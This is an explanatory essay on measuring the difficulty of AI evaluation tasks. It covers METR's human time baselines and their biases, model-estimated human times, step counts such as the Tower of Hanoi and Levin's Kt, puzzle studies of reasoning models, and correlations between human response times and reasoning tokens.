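METR has no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. In the first version of the suite, such estimates drew on the times for similar tasks and on how long people took when checking that a task worked.

Long tasks depend most on these estimates. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. In the previous version of the suite, six of the 14 such tasks had measured times. The cost of skilled labor explains much of this shortage. If half of all attempts at an eight-hour task succeed and failed attempts last as long as successful ones, four successful baselines take about 64 hours of work.

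Kwa and colleagues tested some estimates of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had sorted software repairs into bands by how long they thought each would take. METR's contractors attempted four repairs from the "under 15 minutes" band and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had assigned to that band. For two repairs in the band from one to four hours, the average was 132 minutes, close to the assigned value of 120.

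The test covered only six tasks, and the annotators had estimated times for an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, which the contractors lacked. But it suggests that errors in estimates can vary with the length of the task. Applying a correction based on the short tasks to the long ones would have made the long estimates much worse.

Alexander Barry, who has analysed METR's data, recalls hearing that for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. An error of that size would be serious for any single task, since one rated at nine hours could take three hours or 27.

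METR has nonetheless had to rely on estimates for even longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated (the best AI systems could already do almost all of it), and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. These estimates are the hardest to check, because timing a professional on just one such task could take weeks.

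### How timings go wrong

Discarding failed attempts makes the time ratings of hard tasks too short. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful HCAST baselines out of about 460 attempts, and on the longer tasks often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Suppose two people finish a task in five and seven hours, while two others are still working at an eight-hour limit. The rating would be 5.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, although three of the four people needed longer than that. Evaluators can publish the success rate beside each rating, since a rate that falls as tasks get longer is a warning sign of this bias.

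Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because many people seemed to fail for lack of expertise in the particular task, or because they got bored or were interrupted, and these problems don't apply to an AI in the same way. Counting such failures would make the tasks look harder than they are. They concede that their time ratings are too short where people failed for reasons that would also affect an AI, such as having to guess.

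Poor incentives cause some of these failures. People who are paid by the hour and have no stake in the result can work slowly, so METR asked its contractors to be quick and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. But the bonuses also rewarded guessing quickly, or giving up on a difficult task to try one where a bonus was more likely. In the recordings, some people abandoned tasks that seemed within their abilities.

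The contractors' success rates also suggest that many gave up early. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for an AI and got about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider the figure artificially low. An evaluator can look for this problem by checking whether failed attempts end long before the time limit.

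With so few attempts per task, chance also has a large effect on each rating. If people's times typically differ from the average by a factor of about 2.3, which is consistent with the reanalysis described below, the geometric mean of four successful times will typically be off by a factor of 1.5. A task rated at 60 minutes could easily have a true value of 40 or 90 minutes. With only two successes, the typical error is a factor of 1.8. Readers can estimate this error from the spread of the individual times, but not from a single published rating.

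A more awkward error arises if stronger people do the harder tasks. METR tries to match contractors to tasks that suit their skills, which is sensible if the aim is to get successful baselines. But if its best engineers do most of the long tasks, those tasks get shorter ratings than they would have if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. An analyst can't detect this from the ratings alone, because a fast time on a hard task looks the same as a fast time on an easier one. The analyst also needs to know who attempted which tasks, so as to compare people on the tasks they have in common. Assigning people at random would avoid the problem but produce more failures.

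Some professionals may no longer be willing to spend a day working without AI. Others might accept the job and use AI anyway, and Kwa and colleagues had to discard attempts in which people had used AI tools that the rules didn't allow. The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. The measured times will be too long if the fastest engineers are the ones who refuse, but too short to represent the profession if the people who agree are those who still practise working unaided. Evaluators can at least report how many people declined and how many attempts they discarded.

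### How much the errors matter

METR's original analysis assumes each human time is known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data without this assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from late November, accounting for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks whose human time was only estimated.

Counting the failures raised the time horizons of AI systems by 28% to 47%, so a two-hour horizon would become about 2.6 to 2.9 hours. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. That increase is modest given how uncertain each rating is, which makes sense because independent errors partly cancel out across many tasks.

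Errors that go in the same direction don't cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. Such an error might arise if METR's contractors were all much faster or much slower than the professionals an evaluator has in mind.

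The doubling time, or how long the best AI systems' horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is largely because an error that shortens every human time by the same factor also shortens every horizon by that factor, so the growth from one AI system to the next stays the same. METR also found that adding random errors to the human times made little difference to the trend.

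If stronger people did the harder tasks, the error in the time ratings could grow with task length, which would change the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the necessary data. As an example, suppose the ratings are right for one-minute tasks, but tasks rated at eight hours would take a typical contractor 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. AI systems that appeared to progress from one-minute to eight-hour tasks (8.9 doublings) would really have reached 16-hour tasks (9.9 doublings) over the same period. A measured doubling time of seven months would then really be 6.3 months.

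That correction is small over several years of progress, but the same error would matter more over a short period in which AI systems were advancing only through the long tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the related concern that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a systematic error in their estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Human failures can also affect the trend more if an analyst uses them to set a standard for AI. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to the human attempts and finds the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than people. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But this standard depends heavily on how often people succeed at long tasks, and METR's payment scheme encouraged people to give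 up on them.

### Asking a language model for the human time

Expert estimates are cheaper than baselines but still impractical for millions of tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the difficulty of the jobs people give to Codex, OpenAI's tool for getting AI agents to write software and do other work. An automated system estimated how long each request would take an experienced person, which also meant the researchers didn't have to read users' messages. Between the start of 2026 and June, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

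A model cannot easily estimate how long some requests would take a person. Reorganising a company's billing software, for example, may depend on thousands of files and on decisions that nobody has written down. Even if a model's estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual times, they would leave about half of the variation in those times unexplained. Such estimates would be better for comparing large groups of requests than for rating a single one.

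A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimated hours are right. If the model's estimates were all three times too long, their correlation with the true times would be unchanged, but every request that took more than two hours and 40 minutes would count as taking more than eight. This kind of error affects the tenfold rise less. As long as the error stayed the same from January to June, a rise would still mean that more people were delegating longer tasks, even if the true cutoff weren't eight hours.

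*WeirdML Time Horizons* calculated horizons on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, using model estimates of how long each task would take a median AI researcher working without AI. The horizons doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's seven. This agreement gives some support to the trend but does little to test the individual estimates, since the doubling time would be the same if all of them were wrong by a constant factor. A stricter test would be to have a model estimate human times for the HCAST tasks on which METR has timed people, and compare the estimates with the measured times in minutes, separately for short and long tasks.

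## Counting the steps in a solution

The LessWrong reader wanted a measure of difficulty that reflects the moves a solver makes as well as the time taken. An evaluator can count those moves for a person, an AI model or an ordinary program. The count depends on what the evaluator treats as a single move and whether they include moves that led nowhere.

### Recording an attempt

Suppose a solver has a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap, and must measure out exactly 4 litres. The evaluator first decides what one step is. A sensible choice is a single action: filling a jug, emptying it, or pouring from one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The evaluator then records every action and counts them afterwards.

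One solver fills the 3-litre jug, pours it into the 5-litre jug, can't see how to go on and empties the water out. She starts again by filling the 5-litre jug and pouring from it into the 3-litre jug, which leaves 2 litres in the 5-litre jug. She empties the 3-litre jug, pours the 2 litres into it, refills the 5-litre jug and tops up the 3-litre jug from it. That takes 1 litre and leaves 4 in the 5-litre jug. Her solution length is six actions, and her trace length is nine because it includes the three wasted ones.

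Another solver makes the same opening moves but keeps going. He fills the small jug again and pours until the large one is full, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug. He empties the large jug, pours in the 1 litre and adds another full small jug to make 4. With no false starts, his solution length and trace length are both eight. She found the shorter solution but took more steps to find it than he did, so an evaluator who published only one of the two lengths would show only one of these differences.

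A record of actions leaves out whatever the solver works out in her head. Someone who plans all six actions before starting has a trace length of six, however many possibilities she considered. Asking solvers to think aloud records more of the search, but it may also change how they work. It also isn't always clear which steps to leave out of the solution, since a failed attempt may have shown the solver what to try next.

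### When a lemma counts as one step

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again to sit on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

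M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 in general. Ten discs take 1,023 moves.

Suppose the solver has already proved a lemma (a result that later proofs can use) for moving nine discs from any peg to any other. The ten-disc solution then has three steps: apply the lemma, move the largest disc, and apply the lemma again. An evaluator who wants to include the lemma's proof can write out the solution for each stack size once. One disc needs one line and each larger stack needs three, so ten discs need 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 lines. The same sequence of moves therefore has a length of 1,023, 28 or 3, or 1 if the solver calls a library function (ready-made code) that prints the moves.

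Evaluators can compare the step counts of two solutions only if they allow the same lemmas and library calls in both. *Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives the example of dividing 13,528 by itself. A general division procedure may need more steps for this than for 1,252 ÷ 626, but a solver whose method includes the rule that a number divided by itself is 1 needs only one step. With enough shortcuts like this, the step count of a single question depends more on the solver's method than on the task.

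### Charging for program length as well as running time

A library call can't hide work if the count also charges for the code inside it. Leonid Levin's measure, called Kt, does this by adding the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. For an output x,

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that produce x, of length(p) + log₂ time(p),

where the length is in bits and the time is in computational steps.

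Suppose that only two programs in some simple language produce the output we want. One is 9 bits long and runs for 4,096 steps, so its score is 9 + 12 = 21. The other is 12 bits long and runs for 64 steps, so its score is 12 + 6 = 18. Kt is the lower score, 18, which comes from the longer program.

The sum measures how many steps a blind search takes, on a logarithmic scale. There are 2¹² = 4,096 strings of 12 bits, and running each for 64 steps takes 262,144 (2¹⁸) steps. The formula takes the logarithm of the time but not of the length because one extra bit of program length doubles the total, while the running time itself has to double to have the same effect.

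Hernández-Orallo's definition of difficulty applies the same idea to tasks. The searcher now needs an acceptable method, or policy, and checking one may take several trials if its results vary. Written out, the difficulty is the minimum, over all acceptable policies, of

length + log₂ (steps per trial) + log₂ (number of trials needed to verify the policy).

Suppose the 12-bit program is a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, and the task requires 80%. Hernández-Orallo's formula gives about 35 trials as enough to be 95% confident that the policy meets the standard. Adding the logarithm of 35, about 5.1, raises the policy's score from 18 to 23.1. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time is closer to the standard, so it needs more trials and is harder to find, even if it is just as short and fast.

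The Tower of Hanoi shows how the measure treats a long but repetitive solution. This Python program prints all the moves for ten discs:

```
def h(n,a,b,c):
 if n:h(n-1,a,c,b);print(a,c);h(n-1,b,a,c)
h(10,0,1,2)
```

The program has 70 characters, or 560 bits at eight bits each. It runs for 3,070 steps, counting every function call and every printed move, and the base-2 logarithm of that number adds 11.6, for a score of about 572. A program that contained the list of moves would need more than 16,000 bits, even at two characters per move. Changing the 10 in the program to 20 produces about a thousand times as many moves but raises the score by only ten.

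*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes a test in which people continue series of letters whose difficulty is graded by Kt. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a difficulty of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a difficulty of 12, because it interleaves one pattern that runs backwards through the alphabet with another that skips every second letter. In preliminary experiments, people did worse on the more difficult series. This agreement on short patterns is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Kt would rank software repairs or proofs correctly.

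For tasks of that size, nobody can calculate the minimum. The search for a better Hanoi program is finite, unlike the search for a proof that may not exist, because it only has to cover programs that would score below 572. But it could take around 2⁵⁷¹ steps, which is more than the square of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The score also depends on the language, since the program would be much shorter in one with a built-in command for the Tower of Hanoi.

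### Why an observed count is an upper bound

As with time, a solution sets only an upper limit on the number of steps a task needs. The man with the jugs showed that eight actions are enough. Showing that nobody can do it in fewer than six takes a separate argument, such as trying every sequence of five actions. The Tower of Hanoi is unusual because there is a short proof that its standard solution is the shortest possible. For most tasks, an evaluator has only the solutions that people or programs have found so far.

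Those can stay above the minimum for a very long time, as the history of multiplication shows. The school method needs about n² single-digit multiplications for two n-digit numbers. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better, and within about a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one that did. To multiply 23 by 41, the school method uses four single-digit multiplications. Karatsuba's uses three:

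- 2 × 4 = 8
- 3 × 1 = 3
- (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25

Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, which is the number of tens, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. For longer numbers, the method splits each number in half, then splits the halves, and each split saves a quarter of the multiplications. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers this way takes about 59,000 single-digit multiplications instead of about a million, plus some extra addition.

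In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers to about n log n, which mathematicians widely believed was the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). People had been multiplying for thousands of years by then, so long experience with a task doesn't guarantee that the best known solution is the shortest.

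### Long solutions with short rules

The solution to the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi is 1,023 moves long, but a solver can complete it without planning ahead or making any hard decisions. On every odd-numbered move, she shifts the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction and returning to the first peg after the third. On every even-numbered move, she makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

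River-crossing puzzles can have short solutions that are hard to find. In one version, three actors and their three agents must cross in a boat that holds two, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The shortest solution has 11 trips. The first trip has 21 possible boatloads, nine of which are safe. Midway through the solution, an actor and agent who have already crossed have to row back together. Solvers often miss that move because it seems to undo their progress.

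Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on puzzles like these. They made four kinds of puzzle gradually larger, ran each model 25 times at each size, and checked every move with a simulator. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles were large enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed on the 11-trip river crossing, getting no further than about the fourth trip.

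Accuracy fell as the number of moves rose within each kind of puzzle, but the number of moves was a poor guide to accuracy across different kinds. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger river-crossing puzzles in training. They argue that the amount of search can't explain the result, because the 11-trip crossing has a much smaller search space than the eight-disc tower. The crossing does have fewer possible arrangements, at most 128 for six people and a boat on two banks, compared with 6,561 for eight discs on three pegs. But this comparison applies only to solvers that search those arrangements, and a solver who knows the Hanoi rule doesn't.

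#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Alex Lawsen objected that the experiments had measured something other than reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main points:

- A model needs about 10 tokens to write each move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 discs. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it would stop listing moves to avoid making the answer too long.
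- With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution, yet the researchers had marked models as failing it.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always got it right, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The point about impossible puzzles is right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a later version of their paper, but the remaining failures still began at three pairs. The output limit is a weaker explanation, because models were already failing at eight discs, where the moves take only about 2,550 tokens. They typically made their first mistake after about 40 of the 255 moves. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them.

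Lawsen's 15-disc result is consistent with this. The program is a few lines long, while the full solution has 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether models could carry out a long procedure without tools, which writing a program doesn't test. But the result does show that a model can know the rule for a puzzle and still fail to list all the moves.

#### Later results on the same puzzles

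In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output limits couldn't matter, and the model still struggled from about eight discs. Among solvable river crossings, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

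This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple rule. One pair stays in the boat and takes another pair across on each trip. Nobody is separated from their agent, and 100 pairs need 197 trips. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split some of them up and check who is left with whom. Like the Tower of Hanoi, the crossing with 100 pairs is long but easy because the solver can follow a simple rule.

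Newer models did well on different puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did much better than the others on river crossings, but at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-5 Pro failed while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. On a logic puzzle called Boolean satisfiability, GPT-5 Pro was far ahead and succeeded even at the sixth level. No single ordering of the puzzles by number of moves could have predicted all of these results. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these levels don't mark the current limit.

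Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Each call to the model received the rule and the current position and had to supply one move. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, and called the model repeatedly until one move was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, errors are independent, and wrong votes all go to the same alternative, the chance of getting all s moves right with a lead of k votes is

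(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s).

With one error per thousand votes and a lead of three, the chance of getting all million moves right is 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The model's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs increased, so the moves in a longer puzzle weren't harder. Length made the task demanding only because it allowed so few mistakes. However, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the rule, so their results don't measure how hard the rule is to discover.

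The experiment also gives evaluators a way to choose the size of a step. Its method works only if each step is small enough that the model is likely to get it right and no wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. An evaluator can test whether a step meets these conditions by asking the model for it many times.

### Reasoning tokens as a step count

Reasoning models appear to provide a record of their solution steps, because an evaluator can count the tokens or lines they write before answering. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) proposes grading problems by the number of separate steps in this text and treats that number as the core of a problem's difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi is a counterexample, since its solution can take many steps but follows a simple rule. Step counts could still be a useful guide for more ordinary problems.

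In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of questions that combine several kinds of thinking, the average number of tokens models used on a question rose roughly exponentially with the question's latent difficulty. Averaging across all the models that attempted a question removes much of the variation in how wordy each one is. The result is therefore better evidence for ranking questions by a group average than for judging difficulty from a single trace.

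A single model's trace can be long because the problem is unfamiliar. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) compared trace lengths with the complexity of mazes. The two could appear related when the test mazes resembled those in the training data, but the correlation vanished for other kinds of mazes. Traces can also be short because the model stops reasoning early. In Apple's experiments, models wrote more as the puzzles got larger until they were close to failing completely, and then wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Ranking those puzzles by trace length would have put some of the hardest ones below easier ones.

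Counting only successful traces avoids that problem but still includes padding. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tried to exclude the padding by defining a question's difficulty for a model as the least reasoning after which it answers correctly. They cut each trace off before the first line and after every line, and made the model answer immediately each time. On benchmarks of questions about images, the models could often answer correctly with no written reasoning. MM-Eureka scored 82.1% without reasoning and 82.8% with it on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. On the mathematics benchmark MathVerse, reasoning raised its score from 38.6% to 48.2%.

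This measure counts only the steps the model wrote down, much as the record of the jug puzzle covers only the solver's actions. A correct answer with no written reasoning therefore has a trace length of zero, even though the model had to compute it.

Caldarella and colleagues also found that models often reached the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. If MM-Eureka had stopped at its first correct answer, its MathVerse score would have been 59.5%. Part of that gain may be luck, since a model that answers after every line gets many chances to be right. Five independent guesses among four options would include the correct one 76% of the time. The researchers doubt that guessing explains their result, because models lost correct answers more often on open-ended questions, which are harder to guess, than on multiple-choice ones. Even so, the first correct answer may come before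 the model has a good reason for it, so this measure can make a question look easier than it is.

An evaluator without access to intermediate answers can run the model several times and take the shortest correct trace. If four correct traces have 900, 1,400, 2,600 and 6,000 tokens, 900 is the tightest upper bound they give on the length of a correct solution. But the minimum tends to fall as the number of correct traces rises. A model that solves an easy problem eight times out of eight has more chances to produce a short trace than one that solves a hard problem once, so part of the difference between the two minimum lengths comes from the difference in success rates.

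Models also don't reliably write longer solutions to problems that people consider harder. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared the length of six models' solutions with experts' difficulty ratings for competition problems. Length accounted for 17.5% of the variation in ratings on the HARP benchmark and 6.4% on Omni-MATH. On 360 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, the correlation between length and rating was below 0.10, while human scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings.

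The Putnam problems were all rated 7, 8 or 9, and such a narrow range usually weakens a correlation. But human scores tracked the ratings closely on the same problems, so the narrow range can't be the whole explanation. None of the six models was a reasoning model, and their accuracy on the Putnam problems hardly changed from one rating to the next. Their solution lengths may not have matched the ratings because the problems that were harder for people weren't generally harder for the models.

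## How human time relates to the steps taken

Timing a person is easier than recording every step they take. If all steps took equally long, an evaluator could calculate the person's trace length by dividing the total time by the time per step. This nearly works for routine tasks, but it fails when the solver has to search for a method.

### When the solver knows the method

Response times can reveal mental steps that nobody can observe directly. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, had people memorise a short list of symbols and then decide whether a test symbol was on it. Each extra symbol on the list added about the same amount to the average response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test symbol with the memorised ones one at a time, at 25 to 30 symbols per second. Baylor University's laboratory manual *Searching Short-Term Memory* gives the response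 time for a list of n symbols as 400 + 38n milliseconds. Seeing the symbol and responding take 400 milliseconds, and each comparison adds 38.

Other mental steps are much slower. In Sternberg's (1967) *Retrieval of contextual information from memory*, people asked to name the item that came after the test item on the list scanned only about four items per second. Someone who thinks for one second may therefore have taken four steps or nearly thirty, depending on the kind of step.

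In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) asked people whether two drawings were of the same three-dimensional shape. The time people needed to recognise matching shapes rose linearly with the angle between them, by about one second for every 60 degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most participants said afterwards that they had turned one of the shapes in their minds.

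The steps of a mental rotation are less clear. A half-turn could be one long movement or eighteen small ones, and Funt (1983) argues that a process with many parts working in parallel would naturally produce the same straight-line relationship between time and angle. So a steady relationship between time and the size of a task doesn't show how the solver does the task.

Designers of computer systems have long used such sums to predict task times. *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) breaks an expert's work into small operations and adds up their times. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) explains that a designer can do this before the system exists, as long as the design specifies the user's actions. The table applies the standard times in DePaul University's *Constants and Rules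 for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* to renaming a file "report", starting with both hands on the keyboard.

| Operation | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Move a hand to the mouse | 0.40 |
| Prepare mentally to select the file | 1.35 |
| Point at the file | 1.10 |
| Click | 0.20 |
| Move the hand back to the keyboard | 0.40 |
| Press the key for renaming | 0.20 |
| Prepare mentally to type the name | 1.35 |
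| Type six letters | 1.20 |
| Press Enter | 0.20 |
| Total | 6.40 |

Mental preparation takes 2.7 of the 6.4 seconds, so a recording of the mouse and keyboard would show no activity for over 40% of the time. The model can allow a fixed 1.35 seconds for each pause because an expert at a routine task has little to decide. The University of British Columbia's *What About Keystrokes?* points out that the designer has to supply the sequence of actions and that the prediction assumes the user makes no mistakes. Someone who doesn't know which key renames a file might spend a minute looking through menus, and the model has no operation for that search.

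### When the solver has to find the method

Many evaluation tasks require people to work out what to do as well as do it. Their total time then has three parts:

total time = time on the successful path + time in abandoned attempts + time spent reading, checking and waiting.

Only the time spent carrying out the solution depends directly on its length, and the time spent on failed attempts can be far larger. Suppose a problem takes six moves to solve, each move takes ten seconds, and three moves look plausible at every point. There are then 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences, only one of which works. A solver who knows the right sequence finishes in a minute. One who tries whole sequences in random order, without repeating any, is equally likely to find the right one on any attempt from the first to the 729th. The average is (1 + 729)/2 = 365 attempts, which take just over six hours at a minute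 each, and all but one minute of that is spent on failed attempts.

This calculation leaves out reading and checking, and it assumes that the solver discovers a mistake only at the end of a sequence and then starts again from the beginning. People usually do better. Many sequences share the same opening moves, so a solver can undo the last few moves instead of starting over. The whole tree of possibilities contains 1,092 moves (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729), and a solver who works through it this way makes about half of them on average. A solver who can see at once that a move is wrong needs an average of only two tries at each of the six choices. The table compares these solvers, ignoring the time it takes to undo a move.

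| Solver | Average moves | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the sequence | 6 | 1 minute |
| Sees at once when a move is wrong | 12 | 2 minutes |
| Finds out at the end, then undoes only the last few moves | 549 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Finds out at the end, then starts again | 2,190 | 6 hours 5 minutes |

The solution length is six in every row. How long a person takes on a task like this depends largely on how soon they find out about a mistake. A software fault that produces an error message identifying the faulty line will take people less time to fix than one that only makes a test fail, even if the two repairs are identical.

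People also choose how long to search. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million online games. Players thought longer in positions where more thinking was more useful, and stronger players showed this tendency more. A quick move can therefore mean that the position was easy or that further thought wouldn't have helped much.

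### What equal times can hide

Two tasks that each take a person an hour may have almost nothing else in common. At 0.2 seconds per key, an hour of typing is 18,000 keystrokes, or about 3,000 words. A programmer might spend 59 minutes looking for a fault in a program and one minute correcting it. Someone running a calculation might spend five minutes setting it up and 55 waiting for it to finish. An AI model can produce 3,000 words far faster than a typist, but it may still not find the fault.

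METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would build it gradually, and they have less to look up. The human time for a task may therefore include steps that an AI agent would skip.

Human time also leaves a lot unexplained about which tasks an agent can do. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of them on every attempt, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard for the model, its success rate would have been similar on all of them.

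Luck can produce very different times on the same task, even among solvers who work at the same speed and know equally little about the answer. In the example with 729 sequences, a tenth of such solvers would finish within about 73 minutes if they started again after each failure, while another tenth would need almost 11 hours or more.

### Why dependence between steps matters

Under METR's rule, a thousand one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. The same rule applies to searching ten million words for a few particular facts, since many people could each read a part. Adding people doesn't help when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

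Dependence between choices also makes a search longer. If a solver can test each of the six choices separately, there are 6 × 3 = 18 options to test. If the solver can test only complete sequences, there are 3⁶ = 729 sequences to test. This accounts for the difference between the two-minute and six-hour searches in the table.

By METR's standard, however, even the six-hour search isn't a long task, because 729 people could each try one sequence and one of them would have the answer in a minute. Hard problems can seldom be divided this way, since what the solver tries next usually depends on how earlier attempts failed. Someone who takes over the debugging of a complex system after five hours has to learn what the first person tried before they can understand the remaining faults.

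Mistakes also matter more when steps depend on earlier ones. A wrong result near the start of a long proof can invalidate everything that follows, whereas a wrong answer to one of a thousand separate problems doesn't affect the rest.

### Human response times and reasoning tokens

If human time partly reflects how much reasoning a problem needs, problems that take people longer might also lead AI models to write more. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compares people's response times with the length of models' reasoning on the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers measured that length in tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on how much work it does on a problem.

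They used seven types of problem:

- arithmetic in digits
- arithmetic in words
- syllogisms, in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two statements
- judging whether a set of statements is consistent
- relational reasoning, such as working out an order from a series of comparisons
- intuitive judgments about causes
- ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

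*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares human response times with the number of reasoning tokens models use. In the main results, which are for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the two averaged 0.57 within a type of problem. Across the seven types, average times and average token counts correlated at 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC took the most.

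The second correlation rests on only seven points, so it is less impressive than it looks. A measure that puts simple sums at one end and ARC puzzles at the other will tend to have a high correlation even if it orders the types in between imperfectly. The correlation within types matters more to an evaluator who wants to rate individual tasks. It is 0.57, so token counts would account for about a third of the variation in human times.

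#### How far the result holds up

Hu and Wang repeated the comparison on six of the seven types with two open models from OpenAI. The correlations within types ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the correlation across types was about 0.89. They also compared easier and harder sums, for example without and with carrying, or with two numbers and three. The models wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, as expected if length reflects the work a sum requires.

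Reading time explains part of how long people take. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people short stories with the middle missing and asked which of two explanations fitted better. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right answer was that Alec's phone had rung during a performance. Text length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response time. After adjusting for length, the correlation between people's response time and the number of reasoning tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models.

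DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, still showed a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. The difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 could have been due to chance. Averaging 25 runs with some randomness in the output raised one model's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, probably because a single trace includes false starts that the model wouldn't make every time.

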